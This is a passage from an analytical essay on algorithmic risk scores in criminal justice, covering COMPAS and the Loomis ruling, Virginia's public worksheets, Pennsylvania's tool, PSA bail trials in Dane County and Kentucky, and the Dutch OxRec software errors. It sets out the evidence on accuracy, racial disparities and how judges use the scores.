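Most of what the public knows about the accuracy of COMPAS comes from Broward County, Florida. In May 2016, two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of people the county had scored after arrest. The figures below are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* and given as rates per 1,000 people.

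| Outcome within two years, and score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 370 | 206 |
| Rearrested, low score | 144 | 188 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 218 | 142 |
| Not rearrested, low score | 268 | 464 |

ProPublica compared COMPAS's errors for Black and white defendants. Among people who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score (218 of 486), compared with 23% of white defendants (142 of 606). Among people who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

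The company, equivant, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a score means about the same whoever receives it. Among those with medium or high scores, police later rearrested 63% of Black defendants (370 of 588) and 59% of white defendants (206 of 348). According to *Recidivism and the Failure of AUC*, other researchers defended the tool by arguing that it ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, with an overall AUC of 0.71.

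Both sides had their sums right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) used the Broward data and set out the equation that connects them:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that is rearrested, PPV is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and FNR is the share of rearrested people whom the tool failed to flag. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If two groups have the same PPV but different rearrest rates, their false-positive rates, their FNRs or both must differ. No choice of weights avoids this, so publishing the tool's formula would not have settled the argument.

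In 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept too many rearrested people in its data, which put the overall two-year rearrest rate at 45% when it should have been about 36%. Correcting this hardly changed the error rates within each group. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same records and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants too.

None of these researchers had the formula. To test a tool's accuracy, outsiders need only its scores and records of what happened afterwards, and Florida's public-records law made both available. This counts in favour of the Wisconsin ruling, because a tool can be checked even when its formula is secret, but a defendant cannot learn from such a check why his score is high.

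### Simple rules and the weight of age

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked in 2018 whether COMPAS was any better than much simpler methods. They recruited people online to predict whether Broward defendants would reoffend. Each person judged 50 defendants from a set of 1,000, using a short description that gave age, sex, the charge and the criminal record, and learned after every answer whether it was right. The pooled answers of groups of 20 were right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions also reached about 67%.

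The finding about untrained people has not held up well outside those conditions. In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but statistical tools predicted better than people on three other sets of records. The gap was especially large when people did not learn right away whether their predictions were correct, and judges never do.

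The result for the two-fact formula matters more here because it suggests that, in Broward County at least, the secret formula was no more accurate than a very simple one. The Wisconsin court had a hint of this in 2016, when Abrahamson's opinion cited a 2014 study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and the number of earlier arrests predicted as well as COMPAS did.

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to work out the formula in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They plotted the Broward scores against age and found that the lowest scores at each age traced a curve, whereas the company's published equation implies a straight line. They then subtracted the curve from the scores and found that, after accounting for age and criminal history, knowing a person's race did not noticeably help to predict what remained. They argued that ProPublica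 had seen a direct effect of race partly because it had assumed the wrong shape for the effect of age.

They also found people with long records of serious charges and surprisingly low violence scores. Someone may have entered the answers incorrectly, or the formula may give those charges little weight. Rudin and her colleagues could not tell which because the formula was secret. Company researchers disputed their analysis in the same journal. Three specialists with thousands of scores could recover only part of the formula, so Loomis could not have recovered it from three bars.

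The influence of age should especially worry a sentencing judge. Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin estimated in 2018 that age accounts for about 60% of the COMPAS violence score. Young people reoffend more, so it makes sense for a tool that predicts arrests to count youth heavily. But judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because a young person is less to blame. A judge who doesn't know why a nineteen-year-old's violence score is high may take it as a sign of a vicious character and punish him more harshly for his youth, which ought to reduce his sentence.

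### Warnings instead of an explanation

The court responded to the secrecy by requiring a written notice in every pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The notice must list the limits on the score's use and should carry five cautions, which appear in the left-hand column below.

| Caution | What a judge would still need to know |
|---|---|
| The company has kept the weights secret | Which facts in the file the score already includes |
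| Scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | How often people with this score reoffend |
| Some studies ask whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk | How big the difference is, and which way to adjust |
| The tool compares people with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin; it needs regular monitoring and re-norming | How well it predicts in Wisconsin |
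| The developers did not design it for sentencing | Which questions at sentencing it can help with |

An unsigned 2017 note in the *Harvard Law Review* made the main objection, which is that the cautions tell judges to be sceptical but not how sceptical, and most judges have no way to work that out. It added that judges are also under pressure to use such tools.

The second caution is the least helpful. Every prediction about a person, including a judge's own prediction from experience, draws on what happened to similar people. A judge who accepts the caution still doesn't know how much weight to give a score of 9.

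The Broward figures show what a more useful warning could look like. Black defendants who were later rearrested were 1.6 times as likely to have a medium or high score as those who were not (72% against 45%). For white defendants the ratio was 2.2 (52% against 23%). Suppose a judge thinks a Black defendant and a white defendant each have a 40% chance of rearrest, then learns that both scored medium or high. By these ratios, the judge's estimate should rise to about 52% for the Black defendant and 60% for the white one. Both estimates should rise less if the judge has already read the defendants' records. Florida's ratios may not hold in Wisconsin, but a judge could at least use numbers like these.

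Part of the fourth caution was out of date when the court wrote it. Loomis's scores came from the national comparison, but in January 2016 the department had stopped using it for new assessments. Jackson told legislators about the change six weeks after the ruling. The court did say the notice should change as new evidence arrived.

The ruling is easier to defend as a decision about Loomis than as guidance for judges. His lawyer admitted that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS, and Horne said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. A new hearing would very probably have ended the same way. There was also a case for letting judges see the scores. Bradley pointed out that many decisions in criminal justice rest on intuition without such tools, and there was some evidence that COMPAS predicts better than chance. It had an AUC of 0.71 in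 the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services' *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*. A California study in 2010 found an AUC of 0.70 for general reoffending and a lower one for the violence scale.

The court gave Horne's assurance more weight than it deserved. Horne offered it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people are poor judges of whether a number has swayed them. He had also not seen the new cautions when he sentenced Loomis, and the court cited no evidence that such cautions change what judges do. Abrahamson wanted to go further and require any judge who uses a score to explain on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. An appeal court could then at least see whether the judge had understood the score. The other justices did not adopt her rule, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

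### COMPAS in Wisconsin now

Wisconsin still uses COMPAS widely. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), staff completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, and the department spent $1.16 million from its recidivism fund on the company's software. Officials use the scores to help decide who gets a place on a prison programme and how to respond when someone breaks the terms of supervision.

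COMPAS scores also largely determine how closely Wisconsin supervises people on probation and parole, though staff review the supervision levels and can change them. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Annual Report* (2025) counts 63,618 people under supervision in June 2025, with 44.6% at the "high" level, 33.3% at "medium" and 14.7% at "low". Because nearly half are at the high level, an official can learn little about any one of them from the label alone.

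The role of the scores in sentencing is harder to see. In 2016, Jackson listed sentencing among their uses, both in some counties and in the department's pre-sentence reports. The 2025 reports concentrate on supervision and treatment, and they count assessments and clients rather than sentencing hearings, so they do not show how many judges still receive a score. The software still has functions for preparing pre-sentence reports. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, an undergraduate thesis by Loudermilk Bhatia (2024), used the department's data and suggests that sentence lengths may not follow COMPAS risk levels. This is weak evidence, and it can't show how a score affected any particular case. Some counties use the tool before sentencing. According to St. Croix County's web page *COMPAS*, the results determine who is eligible for the county's diversion and treatment courts, and a court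 can order an assessment.

Norming the tool on Wisconsin offenders does not settle the court's concern about validation. It fixes where the line between a 7 and an 8 falls, but does not test whether people with an 8 reoffend more often. Jackson told legislators in August 2016 that the department had to carry out its own validation study and expected results that autumn. Nine years later, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections described the tool as more accurate than judgment alone, in a section that gave the number of assessments but not how often the predictions came true. It also said the scores covered the next three years, whereas Jackson had said two.

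Judges in Wisconsin may soon see another score. The state's Department of Corrections plans to add the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, which predicts further assaults on a partner, to pre-sentence reports. Its developers have published all thirteen of its yes-or-no questions and how to score them, so a defendant who finds a wrong answer can work out exactly how much it changed his score.

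## Judges given simple, public scoring rules: Virginia, Pennsylvania and bail courts

Virginia has given judges across the state risk scores since 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet, adds up the points and ticks a box if the total is low enough. The state publishes the points, so anyone can work out a score by hand, whereas the company behind COMPAS keeps its weights secret. Virginia's records therefore show what judges do with a score when they can easily find out why it is high.

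### Adding up a score in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened prison terms for violent offenders. To free up beds, the legislature wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders who were heading for jail or prison. It asked a new body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, to study whether a scoring tool could identify them. The tool predicts whether an offender will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community.

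The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2012 Annual Report* sets out two worksheets, one for drug offences and one for larceny and fraud, to replace the single worksheet of 2002. A hypothetical defendant scored on the drug worksheet is 20 and has sold a small amount of cocaine. At 18 he was convicted of three felony thefts and spent two months in jail. He has no juvenile record.

| Fact | Points on the worksheet | At age 20 | Same record at age 21 |
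|---|---|---|---|
| Age at the offence | 9 if under 21; 6 if 21–29; 3 if 30–43; 1 if older | 9 | 6 |
| Sex, with no juvenile record | 2 for a man, 1 for a woman | 2 | 2 |
| Adult felony convictions | 1 for one or two; 5 for three; 15 for four or more | 5 | 5 |
| Earlier terms in jail or prison | 1 for one to three; 8 for four or more | 1 | 1 |
| Arrest or confinement in the past year | Extra points if yes | 0 | 0 |
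| Total | | 17 | 14 |

The worksheet recommends an alternative to the usual sentence for anyone with 15 points or fewer. The defendant, who is 20 years old, has 17. With the same record at 21, he would have qualified. If the person filling in the form had counted one theft too many, his lawyer could show that the correct total was 13 and that he qualified for the recommendation. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, had no way to show how correcting it would change his score.

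Some of the points would surprise a judge who had not read the worksheet. The larceny and fraud form scores sex and offence together. A woman convicted of larceny gets 13 points, more than a man gets for either crime, because women convicted of larceny reoffended most often in the Commission's sample.

A published formula can still produce a wrong score. The 2002 worksheet added points for people who had not worked regularly or had never married, and the Commission told officials to add no points when this information was missing. In fiscal year 2011 it was missing in 14.2% of cases. Some defendants therefore counted as low-risk because officials did not know whether they had worked regularly. The new worksheets left out both factors and were slightly more accurate without them.

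### A box on the cover page

Judges do not need to look at this arithmetic. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac describe Virginia's paperwork in their 2019 working paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The cover page shows the range of sentences that the state's guidelines recommend and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A judge who wants the score has to turn to the worksheet behind the cover page, and the worksheet does not give a figure for the risk of reoffending.

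So the judge can get a complete explanation of the score but not the reconviction rates above and below the cut-off, which matter most for using it. The Commission already has data on these rates. In its 2012 study, 11.7% of drug offenders with 15 points or fewer had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 23.8% of all the drug offenders. These figures imply a rate of roughly 45% for those with more than 15 points. The Commission calculated its percentages from the same cases it had used to choose the points, so the real gap is probably smaller, but even rough percentages would give a judge more information than a tick.

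Virginia's judges can also decline the recommendation without giving a reason. They must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but when the box is ticked, both the alternative and the ordinary jail or prison term count as following the guidelines. Allegheny County's supervisors, by contrast, must justify each override.

Virginia judges decline the risk tool's recommendation of an alternative sentence about half the time. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), officials completed the risk worksheet for 4,225 eligible defendants in fiscal year 2025. The tool recommended an alternative for 49% of them, and 49.3% of those received one. About a quarter of everyone assessed therefore received a recommended alternative, which is the share the legislature originally wanted to divert. In about a third of these cases, the alternative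 included a jail term of less than a year in place of prison.

Judges may decline to divert low-risk offenders partly because they have nowhere to send them. In a survey of Virginia's judges that John Monahan, Anne Metz and Brandon Garrett reported in 2018, a strong majority thought sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, and a strong majority said the alternatives to prison in their area were inadequate at best. A judge who holds both views can accept that a defendant is low-risk and still send him to jail. AP's *Reports: Many 'low risk' offenders not diverted from prisons* (2018) covered two University of Virginia reports which found that the tool had failed to divert thousands of people.

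### What the tool changed

The box does influence sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, which in the tool's first two years meant 35 points against 36. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups' risk is nearly the same, so the score alone can't explain these gaps. Judges were responding to the recommendation, much as some teams in the western child-protection county seem to have responded to a red band.

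To estimate the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with those whose offences or criminal records made them ineligible, before and after July 2002. This difference-in-differences design is more reliable here than in the western county because Virginia had good data from before it adopted the tool and made few other changes to sentencing at the time.

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Level before the tool | Estimated change | Standard error |
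|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 points | 0.9 |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | +0.8 points | 0.5 |

These estimates, from Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), cover about 64,600 defendants. Neither change is statistically significant. The second row is more disappointing because its margin of error allows for a fall in reconvictions of only about 0.2 percentage points. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, so total incarceration stayed about the same. If the tool had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend, new convictions should have fallen.

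The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), also concludes that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

Part of the explanation is that the tool is weak. Its AUC was only 0.579, where guessing would score 0.5. The worksheet's simplicity is not to blame, because a random forest that Stevenson and Doleac built with many more facts, including race, had an AUC of just 0.591. They suggest that the defendants are hard to rank because they are so alike, all of them convicted of fairly minor non-violent felonies. The AUC would be higher if the tool also covered murderers released at 70, who are easier to rank against other defendants.

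Judges also gained little new information from the worksheet, because it draws on age and criminal record, which they already have in the file. The appendix shows that defendants with a higher predicted risk were getting longer sentences before the tool existed, and that this relationship became about 25–30% stronger afterwards.

Judges appeared to use the scores less over time. That would be a sensible reaction to a tool that gave them little information, but we cannot tell from the data whether they had decided the scores were uninformative or had simply gone back to old habits.

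### Young defendants with high scores

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges consistently departed from the recommendations in favor of younger defendants. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

The judges probably did this because they thought young defendants were less to blame, rather than because they disagreed about the risk. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, and judges who see young people return to court year after year have probably noticed. The weight of age in COMPAS creates the same conflict between risk and blame.

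The tool still somewhat disadvantaged young defendants. Relative to older defendants, their chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences became 12% longer. A simulation by Stevenson and Doleac found that the increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges therefore prevented most of the harm the formula would have done to this group, but in doing so they gave up some of the tool's predictive value.

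If the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime by locking up the people most likely to commit it, the judges were wrong to spare a 20-year-old with 17 points, but they may have been right if a sentence should also fit the blame. The worksheet helps a judge see this conflict. Nine of the invented defendant's 17 points come from his age, and a man over 43 with the same record would have a total of 9. A judge who thinks youth should count in a defendant's favour can see how much of the score rests on it, but would have to guess with COMPAS.

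Strictly following the recommendations would also have had benefits. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated giving no custody to anyone below the cut-off, incarceration among eligible defendants fell by about 19 percentage points. When they instead simulated a year in jail for those who would otherwise have gone to prison, it fell by about 7 points. By departing from the tool, judges protected young people with high scores but also kept many low-risk people in custody.

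### Race, at the same score

Judges also used this freedom in a less defensible way, giving Black defendants sentences about an eighth longer than others with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The gap did not shrink when Stevenson and Doleac controlled for their own risk prediction, which included race as an input. So neither differences in predicted risk nor any accepted purpose of punishment explains it.

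Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before the tool was introduced, so this gap is not evidence that the tool made sentencing less equal. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities changed statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the low-risk box. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants.

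The judges could already see how each total was calculated, yet they treated people with the same total differently, so a clearer explanation of the score would not fix this. Written reasons for each departure might at least help an appeal court or the Commission spot the pattern.

Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan found a similar problem with poverty when they gave judges a description of a defendant, with or without risk information. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision making* summarises the result: the information made sentences harsher for relatively poor defendants but not for affluent ones. Perhaps judges who had seen poverty as a reason for sympathy began to see it as a sign of danger once they had risk information. The cases were imaginary, but they show that judges can interpret the same risk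 information differently depending on whom it describes.

### A more lenient result than anyone planned

Virginia's other sentencing tool had the opposite effect to the one intended. It scores people convicted of rape or sexual assault. A high score raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score leaves the range unchanged. People who scored just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below it, as the state had hoped, but average sentences for rape fell after the tool was introduced.

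Stevenson and Doleac guess that this happened because a low score helps judges justify a lenient sentence if the defendant reoffends. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. Virginia's judges also need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years. The number of cases is small, but if the guess is right, the score changed the judge's own risk more than it changed what the judge knew about the defendant's risk, and explaining the score would not alter that.

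Guilty pleas settle about 90% of Virginia's felony cases, and prosecutors can see the worksheet while they negotiate. Some of the leniency towards the young, and some of the racial gap, may therefore come from plea deals that judges merely approved.

### Pennsylvania: a score reduced to a note

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool. The commission spent most of the next decade proposing versions, hearing objections at public meetings and cutting the tool back. Civil liberties groups, defence lawyers and community campaigners argued that it would reproduce racial bias in arrests and convictions. The version that reached the courts in 2020 suggests that the judge get more information, for example by ordering a pre-sentence report, if someone's score is unusually low or high. It does not recommend a sentence.

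The formula is public, so a judge could work out the score, but hardly any seem to have wanted to. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

Pruss puts more weight on how the courts work than on the usual explanations, distrust of algorithms and fear of being replaced, which she argues do not fit what the judges told her. Counties have their own customs about pre-sentence reports, so a suggestion on a form to order one adds nothing where judges already do so routinely, and is a weak reason to start where they rarely do. Some of the tool's intended users also knew little about it because word of it had not spread well. And the commission had responded to critics by removing most of what a judge might have found useful.

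Designers of such tools face a dilemma, because Pennsylvania's cuts made it less likely that a biased score would lengthen someone's sentence but also left the state paying for a tool that did very little. Pruss concludes more broadly that risk tools use up resources without having shown benefits in practice, and the Virginia results support her on sentencing. Her interviews don't show how judges would have treated a fuller version, because Pennsylvania never gave them one.

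The Douglas County teams at least argued with their scores before dismissing them. Most of the Pennsylvania judges did not get that far.

### Bail and the Public Safety Assessment

A bail judge has a narrower job than a sentencing judge. The defendant has not been convicted, so the judge should not consider blame or punishment. The judge mainly has to predict whether the person will return to court without committing a crime in the meantime. Bail is therefore where judges should be most likely to use a public score well.

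The most prominent bail tool is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy, paid for and published. It uses nine facts about age, the current charge and the person's record, and needs no interview. From these it produces a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent crime. The points for missing court fit in a few lines:

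| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another case pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed a hearing in the past two years | 2 for one; 4 for two or more |
| Missed a hearing longer ago than that | 1 |

Someone with a pending case, an old conviction and one missed hearing last year gets 4 of 7 points, which the PSA converts to a 4 on its six-point scale. Age doesn't affect this score. In the score for new arrests, being 22 or younger adds 2 of 13 possible points, so youth counts for much less than on Virginia's drug worksheet.

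A separate table, which each area can set for itself, turns the scores into a recommendation for the judge. This division is sensible because the score estimates how likely an outcome is, while the table reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and a judge can agree with one and reject the other.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied a randomised trial of the PSA at defendants' first court hearings. The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases people on their promise to return, and cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge also received the PSA scores and a recommendation. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the researchers call this the first field experiment of its kind. They found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or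 on what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

It is hard to tell whether a bail decision was right, because when someone stays in jail unable to pay, nobody learns whether they would have come back to court. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way round this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Suppose 1,000 defendants are assigned at random to hearings with the PSA and 1,000 to hearings without it. In the first group, 620 people get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, and in the second group 600 do. Because assignment was random, each group contains about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but it cancels out when the groups are compared. The judge with the PSA released 20 more of these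 people, and so must have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on about 20 fewer.

The real trial found no such improvement. The figures below come from its 1,891 cases.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |

The judge moved slightly towards the recommendations, but the decisions became no more accurate in separating people who would get into trouble from those who would not. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and many of the additional people given cash bail would not have needed it.

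This evidence comes from one county, where the judge was already fairly lenient, so the PSA might help more where judges demand cash from most defendants. Cash bail is also an imperfect measure of detention, since some defendants can pay it. Still, a transparent tool was tested fairly in a setting that suited it, and it did not help. Some of the same researchers have since looked for better rules in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which aims to change the PSA's scoring and recommendations while keeping them just as easy to follow.

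### Kentucky's default

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. For people at low or moderate risk, the default became release without payment. Judges could still demand money if they gave a reason. The state first used its own points tool and switched to the PSA in 2013.

Stevenson studied the law's effects in a 2018 article, using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges sharply changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly. Missed hearings and new arrests also rose. The changes then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits, which judges in Virginia also seem to have done.

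Albright (2023) separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Her evidence suggests that a recommendation changes judges' incentives as well as giving them a prediction. A judge who releases someone on the tool's advice may get less of the blame if that person commits a crime. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar explanation for the shorter rape sentences in Virginia.

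Albright also found that judges followed the recommendations at different rates, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Uneven use alone can produce a gap like this, even if every judge treats both groups the same. Here is an invented example with 200 low-risk defendants in two counties:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Share released without payment |
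|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 90 | 10 | 80% |
| County B | 30 | 70 | 40% |
| Released in both counties together | 84 of 120 (70%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | |

Neither county discriminates between its own defendants, yet white defendants across the state are far more likely to go free. Stevenson's results also point to geography, since she found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different regional trends. Telling judges more about how the score works would do little to close this kind of gap. The state would have to persuade or require judges in County B to follow the default more often.

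### Disagreeing about risk and disagreeing about punishment

A judge who departs from a recommendation may think the score is wrong about the defendant. The hypothetical 20-year-old might have left the friends he used to steal with, or threatened a witness. The judge then disagrees with the score on a question of fact, and later events can show which was more accurate.

A judge may also accept the score but disagree about what to do. Suppose two bail judges both believe that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. The first demands cash when the risk is above 20%. The second demands it only above 40%, because he is more concerned about jailing someone who would have come back. The first judge will demand cash from this defendant and the second won't, even though they agree about the risk. Judges have more room to differ in sentencing, because they must also consider blame, the harm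 to the victim and the chance of reform.

The cut-offs are also choices of this kind. Virginia's legislature originally asked the Commission to recommend alternatives for a quarter of eligible offenders, and the Commission found a cut-off that produced that share. The legislature later asked it to find more offenders to recommend, and by fiscal year 2011 it was recommending alternatives for 53%. In 2004, defendants with 37 points went from "not recommended" to "recommended", although they were no less risky than before. Judges who treat the recommendation as a measurement of danger therefore misunderstand it. A judge may understand it very well and still set it aside after thinking about the sentence.

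Researchers can sometimes tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by checking how often the high-scoring people whom judges spare reoffend after release. Those spared because the judge knew something reassuring about them should reoffend less often than others with the same score, while those spared because they are young should reoffend about as often as the score predicts. Counting how often judges follow a tool cannot distinguish these cases, and it would put leniency toward young defendants and harsher treatment of Black defendants in the same category.

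The simplest way to learn why judges decline a recommendation would be to require them to write down their reasons. In the 2018 survey, most of Virginia's judges opposed such a rule for low-risk defendants. Judges still choose jail or prison for about half the people the state recommends for an alternative. The state can show exactly how a defendant came to have 14 points, but it often has no record of why the judge declined the recommendation.

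## Faulty scores in the Netherlands, Denmark and Japan, and who found them

Officials in Virginia add up published points by hand. Dutch probation officers also used a tool with a published formula, but they answered thirteen questions on a screen and software worked out the score. The software miscalculated scores from the tool's introduction in 2018, and nobody noticed until government inspectors examined the code in 2025.

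The tool, OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism), estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one year and within two, with separate figures for any offence and for violence. Probation officers had to complete it for every report advising a prosecutor or judge, for example on whether to order treatment or ban someone from an area. They used it about 43,500 times a year. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security describes the faults in its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026).

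### Two formulas, swapped

OxRec's developers fitted it to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. Before the Dutch adopted it, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tested it on 15,401 people from Dutch records. Among released prisoners, 44% reoffended within two years, compared with 59% in Sweden, so the tool's predictions were too high. The rate was only 28% among people on probation who had not come from prison. The team kept the Swedish weights, adjusted the rest of the formula, and published one version for prisoners and another for non-prisoners:

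two-year risk of any reoffending = 1 − S^exp(m × total)

The total is the sum of the weights for a person's answers, plus a small fixed adjustment. For prisoners, S is 0.4450 and m is 0.8604. For non-prisoners, S is 0.5612 and m is 0.7741. If the total is 0, the exponential equals 1 and the risk is 1 − S. OxRec labels a risk of 30% or more as medium and 50% or more as high.

The probation service's software used the prisoners' formula for non-prisoners and the non-prisoners' formula for prisoners. It also wrongly treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. Here is what happens to three invented people whose totals are all 0:

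| Person | Correct risk | Risk on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner, six months or more | 55.5% (high) | 43.9% (medium) |
| Non-prisoner | 43.9% (medium) | 55.5% (high) |
| Prisoner, under six months | 55.5% (high) | 55.5% (high) |

The third person gets the right formula because the two mistakes cancel out. This was probably common, since about three-quarters of the released prisoners in the Dutch test had served less than six months. If programmers had corrected the swap but not the six-month rule, they would have created a new error for most prisoners.

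The software also used the wrong weight for drug misuse in the formula for any reoffending, 0.512 instead of 0.571. This made drug users' scores too low, but under the published formula it could lower the estimated two-year risk by at most about 2 percentage points.

### Two facts left out

The Dutch version of OxRec left out two factors used in the original, immigrant status and severe mental illness such as psychosis. The probation service dropped immigrant status because using it would have been direct discrimination, and the Dutch records used to test the tool did not include severe mental illness.

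The formula gave everyone 30.75% of the immigrant weight, because that was the share of immigrants among the Swedish prisoners. This keeps the average right for a group but is wrong for every individual in it. The weight is negative because immigrants in the Swedish data reoffended slightly less often than other people with the same answers. Leaving out migration status to protect migrants therefore raised their scores by up to about 3 points compared with the original model.

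The formula scored every client as having no severe mental illness. Officers had no way to enter a client's diagnosis of psychosis, and the inspectors concluded that such clients' scores were too low.

Seena Fazel, one of the developers, told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the errors came from the local software and that the original developers had no part in them. That is fair for the swap and the drug weight, but both omissions appear in the formulas that Fazel and colleagues published for Dutch use. Fazel also argued that leaving out severe mental illness would have a minimal effect because no more than 3% of comparable groups have it. This is a good reason to expect little change in the average score, but an officer whose client is in that 3% would still get a score that leaves out the illness.

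### How many scores were wrong

The inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and compared the software's result for each with what the full model would have given. They did not recalculate real cases.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
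| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The share of real reports with the wrong category could be well above or below the simulation's 21%, because the simulation counts each combination once, however rare. Half of its imaginary people are women, but in the Dutch test women made up 6% of the prisoners and 12% of the non-prisoners. The inspectorate nonetheless presented the result in its press release, published in English as *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), as a wrong assessment of risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations".

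The inspectors' statement that OxRec had never given a correct prediction would be true even if the software had followed the published Dutch formulas exactly. The inspectors counted the two omissions as faults, and the migration adjustment alone shifts everyone's score a little.

Fazel ran a different simulation, with 100,000 people, and told NL Times that the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%. This may be consistent with the inspectors' figures, which also give an average error of about 1 point for violence. If Fazel instead averaged positive and negative errors together, they would have partly cancelled out. In either case, the average doesn't show how large the error can be for one person, such as the prisoner in the table whose score was almost 12 points too low.

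### Why probation officers and courts did not notice

An officer saw four percentages, giving the risk of any offence and of a violent offence within one year and within two, and a label of low, medium or high for each type of offence. The weights were public, but the software did not display them. The errors were usually small enough to be believable, so a score of 44% that should have been 55% would not look wrong to someone who didn't know the correct figure.

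The Dutch formula was wrong even though the facts entered into it were right, so officers would not have found the mistake however carefully they read the file. They also often never learned whether a client had reoffended, so they could not discover it from experience. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the software fault put wrong facts into a sound formula, so a screener who read the family's file could make up for it.

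Their training also discouraged doubt. In 2020 the minister had told the lower house of parliament in written answers that OxRec helped officers look critically at their own assessments (Tweede Kamer, 2020). In a training podcast, officers heard that their own judgment without OxRec was as reliable as flipping a coin. They also heard that if the tool rated someone's risk as low and they thought it was medium, they could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the next category and adjust their own judgment accordingly. But the faults moved the percentage for any reoffending by about 5 points on average, so officers who followed this advice were paying attention to differences smaller than the error.

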